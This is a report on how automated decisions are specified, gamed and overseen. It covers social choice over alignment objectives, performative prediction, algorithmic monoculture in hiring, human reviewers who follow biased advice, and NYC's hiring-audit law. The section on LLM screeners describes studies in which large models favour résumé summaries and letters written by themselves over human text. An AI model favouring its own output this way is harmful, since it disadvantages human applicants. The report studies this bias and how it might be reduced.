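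| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Nearest | Neediest | Turns |
| Recipients | Neediest | Turns | Nearest |
| Donors | Turns | Nearest | Neediest |

Volunteers and donors prefer "nearest" to "neediest", volunteers and recipients prefer "neediest" to "turns", and recipients and donors prefer "turns" to "nearest". So whichever rule the service adopts, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

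Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result. If the first vote is between "nearest" and "neediest", the winner then loses to "turns". If the first vote is between "neediest" and "turns", "nearest" wins in the end.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a much more general result about combining people's rankings of three or more options. He showed that a method can meet the following three conditions only if one person's ranking always decides the group's: it produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are, it follows any unanimous preference, and it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two.

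The service could avoid the cycle by asking how strongly each group feels. Suppose each group scores the rules from 0 to 10:

| | Nearest | Neediest | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Recipients | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Donors | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 14 |

"Neediest" now wins. But the total makes sense only if a point means the same to each group, which is hard to check. The donors, who slightly prefer "nearest", also have a reason to exaggerate. If they give "nearest" 10 and "neediest" 0, "nearest" wins by 20 to 16.

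### Choosing a rule by its effects on people

A real system makes thousands of decisions, so there are far more than three possible rules. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to simplify the choice by comparing the rules' effects instead of the rules themselves. They assume that each person's utility, a number for how good an option is for them, is a weighted sum of the option's features.

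Suppose the food service makes two equally common kinds of decision, each between a needier organisation and a nearer one. In the first kind, the needier organisation scores 8 points higher on need and 4 points lower on convenience. In the second, it scores 4 points higher on need and 8 points lower on convenience. The service compares each rule with a coin toss, following Wojtowicz and colleagues.

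Compared with flipping a coin, a rule that always chooses the needier organisation changes the scores for need and convenience by half the difference between the two organisations. That is +4 on need and −2 on convenience in the first kind of decision, and +2 and −4 in the second. The researchers call the average effect, +3 on need and −3 on convenience, the rule's impact.

Suppose six recipient organisations each value a point of need at 3 and a point of convenience at 1, while the one volunteer has the opposite weights. To find how much a party benefits from a rule, we multiply the rule's impact on need and on convenience by that party's weights and add the results. For a recipient, the first rule is worth 3 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 6.

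| Rule | Need | Convenience | Each recipient | Volunteer | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the needier | +3 | −3 | +6 | −6 | 30 |
| The needier only if it is much needier | +1 | +1 | +4 | +4 | 28 |
| Always the nearer | −3 | +3 | −6 | +6 | −30 |

On a graph, the impacts of all possible rules, including rules that leave some decisions to chance, fill a shape with straight edges. The total benefit is also a weighted sum, so it always reaches its highest value at a corner of the shape. Finding that corner is a standard problem called linear optimisation, which computers solve quickly even with many features. Here the best corner belongs to the rule "always the needier", with a total of 30.

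The volunteer does badly under that rule, so the service may want to guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than with a coin toss. The guarantee removes part of the shape, and the best remaining point is a mixture in which the service always picks the needier organisation in the first kind of decision and picks it 40% of the time in the second. The service can see how much each person gains or loses from the guarantee. The volunteer's benefit rises from −6 to 0, each recipient's falls from 6 to 4.8, and the total drops to 28.8.

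Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider how to prevent people from exaggerating. If a randomly chosen person settles each decision, nobody gains by lying. In the example, this lowers the total to about 21. The loss can be far larger if a few people have a very strong preference that most others weakly oppose. With real answers about kidneys and food donations, the loss was limited, because people differed more in how strongly they felt about features than in which ones they considered good or bad.

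LLM developers already combine people's judgements, usually by pooling ratings of the model's answers without regard to who gave them. Under certain assumptions, training on pooled ratings has the same effect, on average, as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. So whoever recruits the raters decides how much weight each group gets, perhaps without intending to. In data from 2,387 people who had rated LLM answers, pooling left some of them worse off than choosing at random would have.

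The result depends on utilities being weighted sums of features. If an organisation badly needs its first 50 meals and has little use for the next 50, its benefit is not proportional to the number of meals, although a developer can fix this by counting the first 50 as a separate feature. The method can't account for something that matters to people but is missing from the data. It also scores each decision separately and adds up the scores, so one organisation that loses every close decision counts the same as several that each lose one, unless the features record past deliveries. The method also needs a good estimate of which decisions will come up.

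Adding up benefits, like using the donors' scores, requires a comparison between people, because the service has to decide that one point for the volunteer equals one point for a recipient. If it counted the volunteer's benefit six times, the compromise rule would win by 48 to 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and guarantees has a lot of power, and they leave open who that should be.

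### Whose objectives count?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts by asking whom a system is meant to be aligned with. He treats the AI system as an agent, in the economists' sense, and the people it is supposed to serve as its principals. In his account, misalignment has three sources. The system's objective may be a poor proxy, the principals may be unable to check what the system does, or the system may serve some principals at the expense of others.

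All three faults occur in the cases described earlier: the health algorithm's use of cost, the untested claims for Epic's sepsis model and the insurer's length-of-stay estimates. Fixing one may not fix the others. For example, an insurer with a perfectly accurate estimate could still use it against its members.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, meaning who sets a system's objective, who can inspect it and who can challenge it. He also claims that for complex aims, nobody can measure, even in principle, how far a system is misaligned, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to build a better objective. This second claim seems too strong, since an imperfect count of chronic conditions was enough to expose the health algorithm's fault and produce a better label.

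The main reply to LaCroix's question is that people don't have to agree on objectives if they can agree on a fair way to choose them. Gabriel supports this by arguing that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and that even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not prove it to everyone else. Building that theory into a powerful system would therefore mean imposing it on them.

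He considers three kinds of procedure. The first is to look for principles that people all accept for different reasons, as many do with human rights. This is difficult because people can use the same words to mean different things. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they agreed on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

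People could also ask what they would choose if they did not know their own position, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone choosing a lending rule this way would not know whether she would be the lender, a reliable borrower whom the model wrongly refuses, or a borrower who will default, so she would have a reason to care about all three. But this is a thought experiment, and two people who try it honestly may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

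Finally, people could discuss the options and vote. A vote can give a rule legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot, because people have actually endorsed the rule. But voting can again produce cycles, and people may disagree about which voting method to use. Gabriel accepts that no method is perfect but thinks people can still design acceptable ones.

LaCroix answers that agreeing on a procedure does not fix a bad proxy or make a system easier to inspect. For example, a patients' panel could vote to give care to the sickest, but the developer could still use healthcare costs to identify them, and the panel might not find out for years. LaCroix also doubts that any real procedure is completely fair, since some participants have more expertise, information and power than others.

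A fair procedure is therefore a good way to settle who decides, provided the people affected can also check what the system does with their decision. They may also need to be able to change that decision. Gabriel's own test is whether people still support a principle after seeing it in practice. Many people might have supported the aim of England's 2020 exam algorithm in advance, but the algorithm lasted only four days after students saw their grades.

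## How do people and systems change each other after deployment?

England's exam algorithm ran only once, so students had no chance to adapt to it, but most automated systems run for years. In that time, people learn what a system rewards, and the system's decisions affect the outcomes that developers later use as data. A specification that was adequate at launch can therefore fail even if nobody changes the software.

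### Improvement and gaming

Suppose a lender's score depends partly on credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's available credit that is in use. A woman owes $4,000 on cards with a combined limit of $8,000, so her utilisation is 50%. Her score improves equally whether she lowers her utilisation to 25% by paying off $2,000 or by opening another card with an $8,000 limit. Paying off the debt probably makes her more likely to repay a new loan, but if she opens the card, she still owes as much as before.

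*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes two ways people respond to a predictive model. Improvement changes the outcome the developer wants to predict, while gaming changes only the prediction.

Gaming is one way Goodhart's law takes effect. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model it in *Strategic Classification* as a game with two moves. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and each person then decides whether changing their record is worth the effort. A decision-maker who expects people to do this can adjust the rule. If applicants can easily add 5 points to their scores, raising the pass mark from 60 to 65 restores the old standard for those who do. But a qualified applicant who has 62 points and changes nothing now fails.

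Changing what the score counts may be better. If the lender used total debt instead of utilisation, paying off $2,000 would help the borrower and opening a card would not. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that a decision-maker can encourage improvement only if some way of improving gives people more for their effort or money than every way of gaming. The paper argues that screening people in several stages can encourage improvement in the long run.

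Gaming and improvement can overlap. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that the same action can change both the record and the outcome, as when a course gives an applicant a certificate and also teaches them something. Gaming can also help the decision-maker. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) considers qualified people whose records understate their qualifications, so a firm would gain if gaming got them accepted. In its simulations, fairness rules sometimes weakened disadvantaged groups' incentive to improve if the firm ignored how people would respond, but a firm that anticipated the response could follow the same rules and preserve the incentive.

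### Predictions that change the data

A system can also change people who are not trying to influence it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The bank's next model is then trained on defaults that the last one helped cause.

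Suppose a lender predicts the default rate for a group of similar borrowers. If it charged nothing extra for risk, 6% would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to make another 0.4% of the group default. If the lender predicts a rate of θ%, the actual rate is therefore (6 + 0.4θ)%. Each year the lender retrains by replacing its prediction with the previous year's actual rate.

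| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% |

The prediction settles at 10%, where θ = 6 + 0.4θ. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. If each point of predicted risk instead made another 1.2% of borrowers default, successive predictions would be 6%, 13.2%, 21.8% and 32.2%, and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

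In general, repeated retraining is certain to settle if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity of the data, ε, is the most that the distribution of people's records and outcomes can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the formula that penalises errors, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For squared error in the one-number model, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The lender's ε is 0.4, and each round of retraining leaves the prediction 40% as far from the stable prediction as before, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 and then 0.64.

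If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A school could produce the same pattern by tutoring a group of students whenever their predicted dropout rate is at least 50%. If the tutoring works perfectly, nobody drops out, and the retrained model predicts no risk. The school then stops the tutoring, and the students drop out. Recording who received tutoring would help the developer separate the students' risk of dropping out from the effect of the tutoring.

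Perdomo and colleagues also simulated the process with credit records for 18,357 people, who could change three of ten facts about themselves, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. The simulation treated every change as gaming, so it does not show what happens when some people really improve. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining can also settle with neural networks, and describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

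A stable model can still be a poor one. In the lending example, the 10% prediction would pass a calibration check, because 10% of borrowers do default. Yet if the lender predicted no risk and charged nothing for it, only 6% would default. Even the Brier score, the error measure used earlier for dropout predictions, would improve from 0.09 to 0.06, although the lender might lose money. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one if the data change only slightly in response to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining leads to the model with the largest errors once people have responded to it.

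### Cover letters after LLMs

A cover letter tailored to the job used to take time to write, which made it a sign of interest and ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs. Before LLMs, a worker whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored than another's had the same advantage as someone who bid $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would successfully complete the job.

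After LLMs came into wide use, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored applications, and tailoring no longer predicted success. A screening system built earlier to reward tailoring would now reward something almost anyone can produce in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by simulating a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions from a model fitted to data from before LLMs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer, likewise found that cover letters became less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. Matching rates could have stayed the same while different people got the jobs, but the simulation also predicted a 5% fall in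 average wages, which the second study does not support.

### Do LLM screeners favour text written by LLMs?

Employers who screen with LLMs may add another distortion. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common, removed the opening summaries, and had several LLMs write new ones from the rest of each résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only those two.

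Xu and colleagues found that the larger models strongly favoured their own text, with a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points after adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Smaller models showed much less bias. Three of the large models also consistently chose their own summaries when human readers preferred the human one. Preferences between different LLMs' summaries were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

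In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by instructing the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and, separately, by taking a majority vote among the large model and two small ones.

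| Bias towards own text (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The vote reduced the bias most, but it may make the screening worse because the two small models can outvote the large one. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, a small model was much more likely than the best large models to pick the weaker candidate.

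Newer models still favour some LLMs' writing over others', but the effect is small when they can see the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs. Nine of those models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was only 0.12 points. The evaluators' preference for their own letters varied from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5.

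Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination, the stronger half of 50 candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference in writing tools pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more.

Pagan and colleagues traced most of the effect to measurable features of the letters, above all how closely the wording matched the job advertisement. Applicants can easily game the score by matching that wording. The study included no human-written letters, so it does not show whether newer models still have the strong bias against human writing that Xu and colleagues found.

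### When many employers use one system

A good candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps only if the second employer does not make the same mistake. Her protection therefore depends on how many separate judgements she receives, which may be fewer than the number of employers. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects her with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they use five systems with independent errors, two employers to each system, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 2 in 1,000. If all ten use one system and share its errors, the chance is 3 in 10.

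Many employers share suppliers such as Workday, although they can configure its tools differently. Even judgements from different suppliers may not be independent. The nine models in the study by Pagan and colleagues came from four developers, yet they ranked candidates almost identically, with an average correlation above 0.9. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the researchers deliberately included stronger and weaker candidates.

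*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models the use of such shared systems, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In this model, firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, using either a shared algorithmic ranking or their own. Firms can make weaker hires when they all use the shared ranking, even though it is more accurate than their own.

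Suppose two firms each hire one person from a large pool that includes one outstanding candidate. A shared tool recognises her 80% of the time, and each firm's own recruiters do so 75% of the time. If both firms use the tool, one of them hires her 80% of the time, because when the tool misses her, both firms do. If they rely on their own recruiters instead, and the recruiters' errors are independent, one of them hires her about 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²).

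Later theory is less worrying in some respects. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) challenges the view that monoculture harms applicants in general, because when it shuts one person out, someone else may get the job. Applicants who apply widely gain most from varied systems. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of hiring, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms waste effort when they all interview the same people, and that results can improve greatly if firms take account of one another's choices. But high overall welfare does little to help someone whom every firm rejects.

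### People rejected everywhere

The best evidence on such people comes from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually meant that no person considered them further.

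Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none, compared with fewer than 2 in 10,000 by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in many applications.

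The excess does not show that the rejections were wrong. An unsuitable person may be rejected repeatedly for good reason, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They compared the records with a study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could make employers agree, so the comparison is weaker evidence against shared software than it first appears.

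The system also did not shut anyone out completely. When the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, each of the 939 applicants with results got recommendations from at least 52 models. But an applicant would need to apply for about 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of getting no recommendations, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

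### Is a shared system easier to repair?

The same study supports the main argument for shared systems, that they are easier to inspect. One company's records covered 156 employers, and the researchers could rerun its models to see what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which nobody can do with thousands of recruiters. The records also let Bommasani and colleagues find a problem that pooled figures had hidden. Across all positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, above the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign. But about 11% of the positions they could test separately fell significantly below the threshold for Black applicants.

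A shared system can also be easier to correct. The manufacturer of the health algorithm could greatly reduce its bias by changing one label. If hundreds of hospitals had used their own systems, each would have had to find and fix the fault separately. But the supplier has to give researchers access, as pymetrics did voluntarily, and customers have to install the correction, which many users of Epic's first sepsis model were slow to do.

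Employers can reduce the risk in the meantime by sometimes ignoring the shared system's decisions. If each of ten employers interviewed a random tenth of the people the system rejected, a good candidate wrongly rejected at all ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one interview. The employers would also spend time interviewing people the system had rightly rejected.

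## Do human review, audits and law correct the errors?

A supplier will correct a faulty system only if someone notices the fault and can make the supplier act. Most deployers rely on a person to check the system's output. Some laws require an outside audit, and others let the people affected by a decision ask for an explanation or an appeal. These checks all catch some errors, but reviewers often follow the system's bad advice, audits can leave out most of what matters, and some legal duties no longer apply once a company gives a person the final say.

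### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Human review is the stated norm in hiring. *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that in one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what such a review achieves by having people screen résumés with advice from a simulated AI. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 US residents recruited online. The 16 occupations included well-paid ones, such as construction manager, and poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

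In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore favoured one group by picking both of its candidates and only one from the other.

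Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In later rounds, the AI was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. The severely biased AI recommended every candidate in one group and none in the other.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people did | Poorly paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: people did |
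|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants given moderately biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly. Those given severely biased advice resisted it a little but still chose the favoured group 85% to 91% of the time. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. For well-paid jobs, advice severely biased against White candidates made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates.

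Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, like those used in workplace bias training. Afterwards they seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The four main candidates in the experiment were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's advice. Most participants were probably not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. But a small bias in a tool matters most in close decisions. Each choice was defensible by itself, and the bias appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of them, so a recruiter who reviews one application at a time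 has little chance of seeing it.

### When reviewers improve decisions

Reviewers can do much better when they have information that the software lacks. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and could look up the family's records.

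*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) cites work in which AI assistance made medical diagnoses more accurate. This is evidence that software can improve doctors' decisions. It is harder to show that doctors can improve the decisions software makes.

Human review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she adds. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which creates 45 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 105. If she reversed only 2% of the correct decisions, the total would fall to 78.

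If a tool is wrong in a fraction e of cases, review reduces errors only if the reviewer reverses wrong decisions at more than (1 − e)/e times the rate at which she reverses correct ones. Here e is 10%, so the threshold is 9 times. For a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases it is 49 times, so the reviewer has to be more discerning when the tool is more accurate.

A human reviewer needs time to look at each case. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified résumé, which they consider realistic, while Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The reviewer also needs facts the tool did not have, and the tool's results by group so that she can notice patterns. She needs the authority to change the outcome, including for people the tool has already rejected. Disagreeing with the tool must not leave her worse off. Some former naviHealth staff described supervisors checking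 how closely patients' stays matched an algorithm's estimates, which gives case managers a reason to agree with the algorithm.

### New York City's impact ratio

An audit can find patterns that a reviewer of single cases will miss. New York City began enforcing one of the first US laws to require such audits of hiring software in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants who advance, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

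Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool advances 180 men and 84 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool.

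The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but then nobody checks how those groups fare.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and they are 80 men and 20 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the draft rules, concluded that the proposed measures for scores underestimate bias in a range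 of theoretical examples.

Validity is the biggest omission. A ratio of 1.00, like equal approval rates in lending, can result from choosing one group, or everyone, at random. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that the ratio is attractive because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. The ratio therefore cannot show whether the tool judges qualifications accurately.

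A low ratio does not prove discrimination either, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. *AgentFairBench* (2026) recommends reporting the ratio together with two results from name-swap tests: how often changing the name changes the decision, and the average difference in scores. The name-swap results would show whether the name itself matters, though an LLM may recognise the test. All three measures would detect bias by age or disability only if the auditor looked for it. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to test for either, although both are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

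### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found 13 reports, and 96% of the ratios in them were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a report can contain dozens of ratios, and an audit counts towards the 53% if just one of its ratios is low.

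Many of these ratios could be badly wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the tool in the example above had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate would be 84 / 500, or 16.8%, and their ratio 0.56. If all 100 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.23. With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

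Some audits barely reflected the tool's real use. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, even if little or none of the data is its own. Pooled figures can hide shortfalls in individual positions. In the pymetrics study, the company's overall figures looked acceptable, but about a tenth of the positions fell well short.

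*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The best outside evaluations, such as the studies of the health-cost algorithm and the sepsis model, had individual records and later outcomes, but a Local Law 144 audit does not require outcome data.

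### Why so few employers publish one

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is not covered, even if the recruiter nearly always agrees with the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

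Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. A low ratio may attract a lawsuit, while the fine for having no audit is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines could add up, but only if the city finds out.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem.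 The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff. These changes concern the department's work in general, so they are only indirect evidence that enforcement of Local Law 144 has improved.

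### When does a human decision escape the rules?

European law has a similar problem of definition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

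In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever a credit score implied. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that lenders, not the agency, made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that companies must explain to people in an understandable way how they used their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

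The SCHUFA test depends on how much the software influences decisions in practice, which is the right criterion given how closely Wilson's participants followed the advice they received. It is harder to apply than a rule about who signs the decision, because a court needs evidence of how often staff depart from the score.

The EU's AI Act covers many systems even when a person makes the final decision. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and school admissions and marking. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the systems and keep their logs. Developers will have to design the systems so that those people can recognise automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People affected by a decision can ask what role the system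 played.

These high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates, so nobody yet knows how well the duties work. The Act does not forbid employers from penalising reviewers who disagree with the AI, and a trained reviewer with full authority may still have only a minute to review each file.

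### Explanations and appeals

US credit law has required explanations for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a copy and dispute mistakes in it.

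Explaining a decision to the person it affects works well for correcting an error about that person, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It helps much less with a bad target or an unfair pattern. An applicant who learns that her income was too low cannot tell whether the lender approved other people with the same income. The explanation may also be wrong, as Massachusetts alleged of those given by the lender Earnest.

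Appeal rights are similarly limited because they only help people who use them, and Medicare Advantage members contest few of their denials. Medicare also restricts how insurers decide to end coverage. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said that an insurer can use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but cannot end coverage based on that prediction alone.

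In US schools, federal privacy law lets parents inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. They cannot use that procedure to contest a teacher's grade, and a dropout score is hard to prove inaccurate because it is a prediction.

### The American states

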